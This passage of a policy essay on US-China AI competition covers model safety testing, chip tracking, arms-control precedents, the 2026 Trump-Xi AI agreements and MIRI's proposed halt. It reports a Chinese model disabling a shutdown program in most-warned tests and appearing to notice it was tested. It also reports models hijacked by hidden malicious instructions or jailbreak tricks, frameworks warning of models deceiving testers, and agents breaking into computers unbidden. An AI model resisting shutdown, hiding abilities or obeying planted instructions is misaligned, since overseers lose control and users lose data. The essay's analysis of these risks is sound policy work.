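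These tests can help safety by showing officials what criminals will soon be able to use. CAISI found that, with a common trick for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this later Chinese model did better, refusing most openly malicious cyber requests, but that it refused none of ten tasks that involved working step by step towards a usable attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. The developers of these models release the weights, so anyone who runs the models on their own computers can remove the safeguards.

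Governments can also use the same testing as propaganda. When CAISI published its first evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Chinese developers have little reason to trust a laboratory whose boss talks like this. Politics can also affect when results appear. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department did not release the results for months. By July 2026 CAISI and the British institute could publish results for Kimi K3 a week after its release. *Red Lines* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends an assessment within 72 hours.

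Evidence that China is behind has not reassured many Americans. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down, and getting no clear answer. CAISI's published tests also provide little evidence about loss of control, because they measure what the Chinese models can do and how easily people can misuse them, but not whether the models resist correction by their operators.

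The Beijing organisation Fangcun AI tested whether DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 would disable a program that could shut it down during a series of tasks. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled the program in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when told explicitly to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

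Such reports are rare in China. According to Arab48, the research company SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 model releases by nine large Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6 percent. The companies may have done more testing that they did not publish.

### Weapons that obey orders

Armies want weapons that always work when a commander orders an attack and never work otherwise. In the 1960s the United States fitted coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use one without authorisation from above. It did this to keep control of its own weapons, and the locks made the world safer without any agreement with the Soviet Union.

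Unreliable automation also kills the people who use it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Such incidents give militaries a reason to want better testing, whether or not they worry about superintelligence. In 2012, well before today's AI, the Pentagon issued a directive that required autonomous weapons to be rigorously tested and to leave room for human judgement over the use of force.

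Research on making military AI reliable could also help prevent loss of control, since both problems involve systems that ignore instructions in unfamiliar situations. An army could not use a drone that resisted shutdown as often as Fangcun's test model did.

But soldiers and safety researchers want somewhat different things. Soldiers mostly want a system to obey its commanders, and in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the appeals court treated a model's refusals as a danger to the military. A perfectly obedient system could still carry out a terrible order or help a small group seize power. Greater reliability may also encourage armies to use AI in more situations, so accidents may not become less common. Safety would benefit most clearly from reliable ways to stop a system, which an army needs when a weapon goes wrong and which would also help people keep control of other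 AI systems.

### Defending against cyberattacks and disease

Both governments have strong reasons to repair flaws in their banks, power grids and hospitals, and those repairs help whether the attacker is a foreign spy, a criminal or a rogue AI system. The House committees describe breaches of several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese AI hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. They also cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release only five months earlier. That developer competes with Z.ai, but in July CAISI had already judged Z.ai's previous model probably the best at cyberattack of any with freely available weights.

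America's National Security Agency, FBI and infrastructure protection agency responded with joint advice in September. *Red Lines* recommends official alerts and a centre where companies could share information about AI-related attacks.

Cyber defence can backfire, mainly when an attacker exploits a newly discovered flaw before its owner fixes it. A government that learns of a flaw may also keep it secret so that its own spies can use it. Colville describes how Z.ai published a list of flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model and claimed that all of them were already public. The company later removed the list and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. This may be ordinary caution, but it also gives the Chinese state more influence over who hears about a flaw.

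States have an even stronger motive for biological defence, because vaccines, disease monitoring and clean air also protect people from natural epidemics. Trump's Action Plan proposed that scientists with federal funding buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders and customers. Such checks matter more as AI spreads specialist knowledge. *Red Lines* reports that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6 percent on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6 percent, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. Checking DNA orders is worth the small cost, even though a test score does not show that a model could guide an amateur through an attack. However, secret research into defences can look like a weapons programme or turn into one.

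### Knowing where the chips are

The American government wants to track advanced chips because smuggling undermines its export controls. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the agency that enforces the controls has very few resources.

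Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who studied five ways of locating a chip. He and his colleagues judged only two good enough: sending an inspector, and having trusted servers send the chip a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. In each of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, signals caught at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. Feldgoise thinks signals have serious limitations, but he still recommends inspections mainly as a supplement.

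American politicians have become much keener on tracking exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to track their location or keep an inventory of them. In March 2026 the chip industry's association called the act's proposals "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the act, says representatives of Nvidia told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). As of November, the White House had discussed the chip measures with Congress but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill,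 Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia had announced that week that foreign companies renting out its chips must adopt software that can track them.

Safety advocates have argued for chip tracking by appealing to the government's own goals. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, says tracking would make America more competitive, because officials could approve more exports without enabling smuggling. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a research paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests combining location checks with a central registry of chips. The same records could later help two governments check that neither was hiding chips covered by an agreement between them.

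However, a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Tracking could also drive away customers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether other countries would continue to trust American technology that contained such controls. In July 2025 the Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden means of tracking or control. If suspicion pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, American tracking will cover a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

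### Competing for customers

Chinese and American companies both want the rest of the world to use their models, and a government can help its own companies by making their products trustworthy, which would matter to customers such as banks. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on, for instance by sending customers' passwords to an attacker.

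Ten months later, CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with any of the published attacks it tried, although it had more success with attacks it developed itself. Nobody has shown that bad publicity caused the improvement, and the two models came from different companies. GLM-5.2 still gave fuller answers to dangerous biological questions than its American competitors did. Commercial pressure may explain why it was better protected against hijacking than against biological misuse, since hijackers can steal customers' passwords, while most of the people who would die in a biological attack are not customers.

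Even safety measures that protect customers have to compete with low prices. The House committees found that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Fangcun noted that the DeepSeek model it tested was the most used on OpenRouter in the week after the model's release. Fangcun's report was not yet available, and buyers used the model despite having little published evidence of its safety.

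Agreed standards could help buyers compare AI products. The United States and nine other governments, including Britain's, already share methods for testing AI. But China and the United States may still promote rival standards that suit their own companies. They also disagree about what makes AI trustworthy. CAISI faults DeepSeek's models for repeating Chinese government propaganda, while Chinese regulators require companies to control political content.

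### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox shows that rivals can compete to do good. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate the disease, which still killed about two million people a year in the 1960s. He made the proposal at the World Health Organization's assembly in Minneapolis, soon after the Soviet Union returned to the organisation from a long boycott. The United States was already the main backer of a campaign against malaria, so smallpox gave the Soviet Union a cause of its own. The Soviet Union also had a practical interest, since travellers could bring smallpox back to a country that had got rid of it.

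The assembly adopted the proposal in 1959, but the campaign had little money and made slow progress. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson promised American support, and the United States then paid for a large campaign in west and central Africa. The United States also stood to gain, because it was spending roughly $150 million a year on vaccination and border checks against a disease it no longer had. The American D. A. Henderson led the World Health Organization's expanded programme. By his account, the organisation's director-general expected it to fail and wanted an American to take the blame. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

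Rivalry seems to explain the start of the campaign better than its success. In "A Pox on Your Narrative" (2010), the historian Erez Manela treats the campaign as superpower cooperation that Cold War histories had neglected. Soviet vaccine and American money were useful because an international organisation combined them. The campaign also had advantages unrelated to politics. Smallpox infects only humans, and a vaccine that survived tropical heat let health workers contain outbreaks in remote places.

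Prestige worked as a motive because anyone could count the remaining cases, and neither superpower lost power by ending the disease. Progress in preventing loss of control of AI can't be measured this way. A closer AI equivalent would be finding and repairing flaws in free software that both countries use, since each repair is visible and helps everyone.

While Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet military was preparing to use it as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the biological weapons programme who later defected, described this in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). Eradication made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating. A government's sincere contribution to a safety project is therefore poor evidence about what it is doing in secret.

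### Which measures hold up

Marsh judges policies by tracing their effects through four possible futures. In the best one, the United States and China agree to slow down. In the second, the American government builds a lead of at least a year and uses that time to work on safety. In the other two, companies race, and the front-runner cares either somewhat about safety or not at all. Marsh and his colleagues think an agreement would at least halve the risk of catastrophe compared with a government-led race, but that races between companies are more likely. The table applies this test to the measures above and to equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Marsh discusses weight security, a chip registry and this equipment, and the other rows extend his method.

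| Measure | If the two states agree to slow down | If they race |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight security at level 5** | Prevents theft but makes secret research easier | Protects the lead but may speed up the leader and frighten its rival |
| **Testing foreign models** | Gives each side practice in judging the other's models | Can correct exaggerated fears, if officials believe the results |
| **Reliable military AI** | Reduces accidents | Reduces accidents but may encourage wider use |
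| **Cyber and biological defence** | Limits misuse of models that already exist | Limits misuse, unless the work also produces new weapons |
| **Registry of chips** | Helps to reveal hidden chips | Helps to catch smugglers |
| **Equipment that prevents training** | Lets companies keep earning money from their existing models | Has little use |

Anything that lengthens the American lead could also make an agreement either more or less likely. If Americans want an agreement and China is stalling, a stronger American position may persuade China to negotiate. But if both are fairly willing, making a race less dangerous for the United States could give it less reason to agree. Marsh therefore has little confidence in level 5 security or export controls, and prefers the registry and the equipment that prevents training.

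The registry passes the test of premise four because officials who care only about smuggling already want something close to it. The equipment does not pass yet. Marsh thinks it would require a few thousand trained installers and inspectors, and a government that expects no agreement has no reason to pay for them. Of the measures in the table, the equipment would do most to slow dangerous training, so states have the weakest motive to adopt the measure advocates most need. That motive is likely to stay weak until leaders take loss of control seriously.

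Marsh wrote in 2025 that only a handful of people in the American government understood what AI companies were trying to build. He proposes a joint committee of Congress that would have two years to work, expert staff and the power to summon company heads. A committee would not reduce the United States' lead, so opponents could hardly claim that it helped China.

China's AI safety framework, published in September 2026 under the supervision of the country's internet regulator, already warns that models might acquire resources without permission, deceive their testers and conceal their abilities, Arab48 reports. The framework does not show that Xi or the Politburo would give up anything to prevent such behavior. But Chinese officials who doubt American warnings can now find the same ones in their own government's documents, and can read in Fangcun's report how a Chinese model behaved when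 it faced shutdown.

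## Agreements between states that remain rivals

A government can guard its own AI models and repair its own software alone. But without an agreement, it cannot make a rival's laboratories more careful, and it may not find out in time if a rival's AI system escapes. Enemies sometimes make agreements, so safety advocates who take the rivalry between the United States and China as given can still pursue them, though they should expect such agreements to be rare and narrow.

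*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why rivals work together on sensitive technology. They may face a danger that neither can manage alone, want to avoid starting a war by mistake, or need to share costs too large for one country, as the United States and Russia did with the International Space Station. A state may even give its rival a technology because the state itself is safer if both have it. But Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, following the economist Thomas Schelling, notes that each side also wants the best position it can get, and this can outweigh the benefit they would share.

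### Why arms control is rare

An arms race is expensive, and the two sides could often agree to the same balance of power with fewer weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this explanation is incomplete. A state could ease that fear by letting its rival's inspectors look anywhere, which would cost almost nothing compared with an arms race. States refuse because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to defeat it.

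Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

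Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. If we ignore the small discount they apply to future gains, the first state keeps its promise when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a period of cheating produces a new weapon, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is what the cheating state would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the total the two states save by having a deal, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for good behaviour. The cheating state loses that reward if the watcher notices the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, because a finished weapon soon becomes known.

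Suppose S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. If cheating has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the watcher needs an 11 percent chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the watcher needs 31 percent, and at 30 percent it needs 57 percent. So the faster a state can build a weapon, the more closely its rival must watch.

A state can also safely allow only so much monitoring. Beyond some point, the other state learns so much that it would do better to attack than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating stays below that point. Coe and Vaynman test this idea on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

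| What states tried to limit | How they could check | What inspectors might have learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large warships**, 1920s and 1930s | Spies and newspapers could follow years of construction | No inspectors needed | Naval treaties |
| **Armies and air forces**, same period | Only by inspection, because civilian factories could build bombers | How few supplies Britain had | No agreement |
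| **Long-range missiles**, 1972 | Satellites could see the silos | No inspectors needed | SALT I |
| **Mobile medium-range missiles**, 1987 | Inspections, with a sensor at a missile factory | Little, because the sensor did not reveal the design of permitted missiles | INF Treaty |

The sensor made a big difference because it revealed only one fact, which made it easier to accept than open-ended inspections. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to become more likely when states can see more from a distance, when their societies are open, or when both trust an outside body to inspect and report only violations.

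Frontier AI looks like a hard case. Data centres are as easy to see as battleships, but satellite images cannot show whether one is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. An inspector inside could find out, but might also learn how to break in. Some data centres also run models for military and intelligence agencies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that cooperation is hardest when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. AI fits that description, and a secret project could also succeed quickly.

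The positions of the United States and its main rival have partly reversed since the Cold War. The Soviet Union was far more secretive than the United States, so the United States pressed harder for inspections. Today Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American officials can test them directly, while China cannot do the same with the leading American models. But officials cannot learn from published weights what a company has chosen not to release.

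Some critics think that even successful agreements do harm. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington becomes so attached to the process that it overlooks cheating and keeps complying itself. It cites the strategist Colin Gray, whose *House of Cards* (1992) argued that states which need arms control are too hostile to achieve it. The warship and missile agreements in the table are evidence against Gray, since they were made between rivals. The complaint about overlooked cheating is stronger, and suggests that governments should decide in advance how to respond to violations.

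Agreements also need support at home. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows that officials can back the same treaty for different reasons, such as reducing weapons, making the balance more stable, or restraining the rival where it is strong. The Nixon administration combined all three in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. An American official who cares only about staying ahead of China might therefore support an agreement that safety advocates want for other reasons. Vaynman's later book argues, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible. If so, safety advocates have reason to prepare proposals before anyone in power wants them.

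### Keeping other countries out

Rivals may also agree because they share an interest in keeping others weak. Coe and Vaynman's earlier paper, "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015), explains the spread of controls on nuclear weapons this way. Two companies that dominate a market may compete fiercely and still cooperate to keep out a third. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose influence if more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Each was also best placed to restrain its own allies, and had more reason to do so if the other did the same.

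The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, and other members promised not to acquire any. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Moscow told Washington, both put pressure on the South African government, and the test did not take place. The superpowers kept arming against each other even as they worked together to exclude others, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile more than quadrupled in the two decades after the treaty.

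The same arrangement seems harder to apply to AI, even though only two countries are at the frontier. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump suggested in November that no others were close. The American and Chinese governments both want the rest of the world to use their companies' AI, whereas neither superpower relied on selling nuclear weapons for income. China also presents itself as the champion of developing countries, so it could hardly join an open effort to hold them back. The best tool for keeping newcomers out is control of advanced chips, which the United States is already using against China.

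The two governments have a clearer common interest in keeping small groups of criminals or terrorists from getting an AI that can help them make a biological weapon or break into a bank. Yet a serious agreement would probably require Chinese companies to stop publishing the weights of their most dangerous models. The companies win customers abroad with those cheap, adaptable models, so Beijing would want something substantial in return. Such a deal would also do little about loss of control, because the two countries most likely to build a system that escapes would still be allowed to build it.

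### Three bargains from the Cold War

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, cut across each other's bows and pointed their guns at each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of each other and signal what they were about to do, and banned mock attacks.

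The agreement made crews on both sides safer and lowered the risk that an accident would turn into a battle. It also gave the Soviet navy American recognition as an equal. It did not limit how many ships either side could build or where they could sail. Nobody needed inspectors, because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. Officers from both navies met privately every year to review the latest incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

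Rivals can reach an agreement by leaving out what they cannot verify, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did in the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. They had spent years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviets suspected that the inspectors would be spies and would accept no more than three. So the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them to continue underground.

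The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced radioactive fallout for people in the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Both superpowers kept their weapons programmes, however, and held most of their nuclear tests after the treaty. President Kennedy had hoped it would hinder China's nuclear programme, but China refused to sign and tested its first bomb the following year. Advocates of AI safety could copy the treaty's approach by looking for dangerous activities that outsiders can detect. But the treaty still allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect, and the most dangerous AI research may resemble those tests more than explosions in the air.

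The third bargain was hardly a formal agreement. In "Keep Your Enemies Safer" (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why a nuclear power sometimes helps a rival make its weapons safer and sometimes refuses. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about the basic design of the coded locks it was fitting to its nuclear weapons. The Soviet government gained a way to keep control of its weapons, and the Americans gained some protection against a Soviet officer who might act without orders. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons.

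Later requests were more difficult. In the 1990s the United States refused to share such locks with China, partly because it feared revealing how American weapons worked. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its weapons but withheld its most advanced locks, and Pakistanis worried that American devices might contain a hidden off-switch. Ding attributes the difference to how complicated the technology is. An expert can explain a simple idea in a speech, but modern safety systems require engineers from both countries to work together for a long time and pass on unwritten know-how, which they will do only if they have learned to trust each other.

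AI safety includes both kinds of knowledge. Researchers at a Chinese laboratory can read an American paper about how models hide their abilities from testers, but learning to run those tests well on an unreleased model would probably take much closer contact. Ding's argument therefore gives advocates a reason to protect ordinary scientific exchange, even when the governments agree on nothing. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and still held that position in the latest complete data. However, most of the American work had no foreign co-author.

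### What rivals could safely work on together

Whether a joint project on AI safety would endanger the countries that take part depends on the project. Bucknall and colleagues suggest asking whether it would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. The first question matters because safety research often makes AI more useful. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models better behaved, but also better products.

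They apply these questions to four areas and judge two of them easier than the others.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Checking how much computing power a training run used | A rival may learn about chips and security, or build in a way to cheat | Easier |
| **Shared protocols** | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments may push rules that favour their own companies | Easier |
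| **Infrastructure** | Shared computers or software for safety research | A rival may use them to build more capable AI | Harder |
| **Evaluations** | Testing whether a model can help to make weapons | The tests may reveal secrets about weapons | Harder |

Verification confirms a claim that a developer has already made, such as what data it trained a model on, whereas an evaluation finds out something new about the model. A rival therefore learns less from verification, if the method works as it should. The sensor in the INF Treaty likewise confirmed claims about missiles while limiting what the other side learned.

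Nobody yet has a reliable equivalent for AI. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for checking how computing power is used are at an early stage. The equipment would also have to withstand tampering. They recommend developing it in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that neither country could easily hide a back door. If American and Chinese engineers built it together, each government would have more reason to believe the results. This work makes sense even if neither government wants a treaty today, because a government that later wants one will need a way to check compliance.

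Shared protocols carry less risk, since they mostly record what both sides already know. They may also achieve less, because two governments can agree on how to define an incident without telling each other about any. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately compare only the risks of these areas, not their benefits, so their ranking shows where officials are least likely to object, which may not be where cooperation would do the most good. For example, joint tests for loss of control might be very useful, but they are a form of evaluation, an area where cooperation is harder.

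### If neither side can have a monopoly

Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argue that the United States should cooperate with China on some things because it cannot prevent China from having powerful AI. According to Brundage's summary in *New Article with Grace Werner*, both countries will end up with dangerous capabilities whichever develops them first, so the United States has an interest in China handling its AI responsibly. They expect vigorous competition to continue in other areas.

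This argument is useful because an American official can accept it without trusting China. It also requires fairly few assumptions. If the American lead is seven to thirteen months, China will probably have any given capability within about a year of the United States, and an accident in a Chinese laboratory could then hurt Americans. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence will stop all others could reject the argument, but would still have to worry about Chinese systems until then.

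Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a similar fear but draws a different conclusion. Frudd reports that in November Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The two conclusions are compatible, because a country can improve its own defences and also help its rival avoid accidents. They conflict only when the help makes the rival much more capable.

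Suppose that sharing a safety method would cut the chance of a disaster caused by Chinese AI from 10 percent to 5 percent, and that the American government considers a Chinese victory half as bad as a disaster. Sharing the method would then be worthwhile unless it raised China's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A method for detecting when a model resists shutdown would probably meet this condition, but one that let China safely release a much more powerful model might not.

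### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China first discussed AI at a summit in 2023, and their officials met about it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation. Bucknall and colleagues write that the two leaders also agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the published wording does not go that far. It would still allow an AI to analyse a warning or recommend a launch, as long as a person decided whether to launch.

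The statement included no way to verify compliance, and an outsider could not easily tell how a president had reached a decision. It is still fairly believable, because hardly any leader would want to let a machine start a nuclear war, which makes what Coe and Vaynman call the temptation to cheat low.

The talks continued after Trump returned to office. When he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate. It was unclear how the White House responded, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). The article also notes that several informal deals between the two countries had collapsed that year because they disagreed about what they had committed to.

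The talks became more specific in September 2026. Just before Xi's visit to Washington, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a way to communicate about AI (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Afterwards, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

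The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Reuters reported that China's statement called it an AI dialogue. More importantly, the White House gave no date for opening the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

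Bessent described larger ambitions in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them. He also said that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. Exchanging methods would be closer to a shared protocol than to a joint evaluation, so it would avoid some of the dangers that Bucknall and colleagues describe. But this was Bessent's expectation, and his speech does not commit China to anything.

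Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference and told Fox News that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if the regulations destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

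The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua on Xi's call for human control of AI, in a passage that does not mention military decisions. China may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but the public evidence for the military part comes from the American side.

| Meeting | What the governments published | What officials added | What remains undefined |
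|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | People will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | | How far AI may influence that decision |
| **September 2026** | A dialogue and an incident channel | | When the channel opens, what it covers and what each side must disclose |
| **November 2026** | Xi's call for human control of AI in general | Bessent's account of an understanding on military decisions | Which actions are "major" and what a human must do |

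TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work or who will monitor it. Bessent's words allow for very different rules. If a human must take part in "any" military decision, a drone could not choose a target by itself. But he also said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A general could meet that condition by approving an attack and then letting thousands of drones pick their own targets.

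Armies also have more reason to break this promise than the one about nuclear weapons. A drone that loses radio contact is useless unless it can act alone, and a commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. On 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Nothing Bessent described would clearly prevent that command from operating.

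The incident channel may be more useful, because both governments could need it soon. In 2026, American companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. If agents like these attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might think the American government had ordered it. A quick explanation, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation. It would also help both countries stop the agents.

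The two countries' existing crisis channels do not always work. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. A government might also hesitate to report an AI incident because the report would reveal how capable its systems are or how badly it guards them, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The navies dealt with similar difficulties by agreeing on signals in advance and meeting every year, whether relations were good or bad. An AI channel could copy this, with a short list of incidents that each side must report, named technical staff on both ends and regular practice calls.

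The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Agreeing there on a list of incidents and a date for opening the channel would be a modest achievement, and neither government would have to give up any power.

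## Trying to slow or end the race, and how to divide effort

Nothing Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 would stop either country from building superintelligence. Some safety advocates want to stop both. They argue that if superintelligence would escape human control, the country that builds it first wins nothing, so neither government has a good reason to race. On this view, governments race only because their leaders don't believe in the danger, and an advocate's most important job is to convince them of it.

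Leaders would not have to be certain of losing control of superintelligence to prefer a joint halt. Suppose a government thinks losing control would be as bad as keeping control would be good, compared with nobody building superintelligence. Even if it were sure to win the race, it should prefer a halt unless it has a better than even chance of keeping control. If it thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as keeping control would be good, it should prefer a halt unless it is at least 91 percent sure of keeping control.

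Trying to slow or end the race leaves most of the rivalry in place, because a government that fears and dislikes its rival can still want both to stop. Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares a halt to a defensive alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. But each leader must also believe that the other now wants to stop, or be able to check what the other is doing. Otherwise two frightened governments could keep racing because each expects the other to continue.

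### MIRI's proposed halt

MIRI has drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The agreement would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

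| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| **Training with more than 10²⁴ operations** | Banned |
| **Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations** | Needs approval and monitoring |
| **Training with fewer than 10²² operations** | Free |
| **Keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips together**, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in monitored facilities |
| **Research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify** | Banned or supervised |
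| **Running existing models, and building specialised AI for medicine or driving** | Allowed |

DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so companies could keep running it but could not train another model on that scale.

The draft restricts research because people keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and could then be trained without approval under the draft. To enforce the research ban, member countries would interview researchers, track where they work, place American and Chinese auditors in risky organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments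 to monitor many of them.

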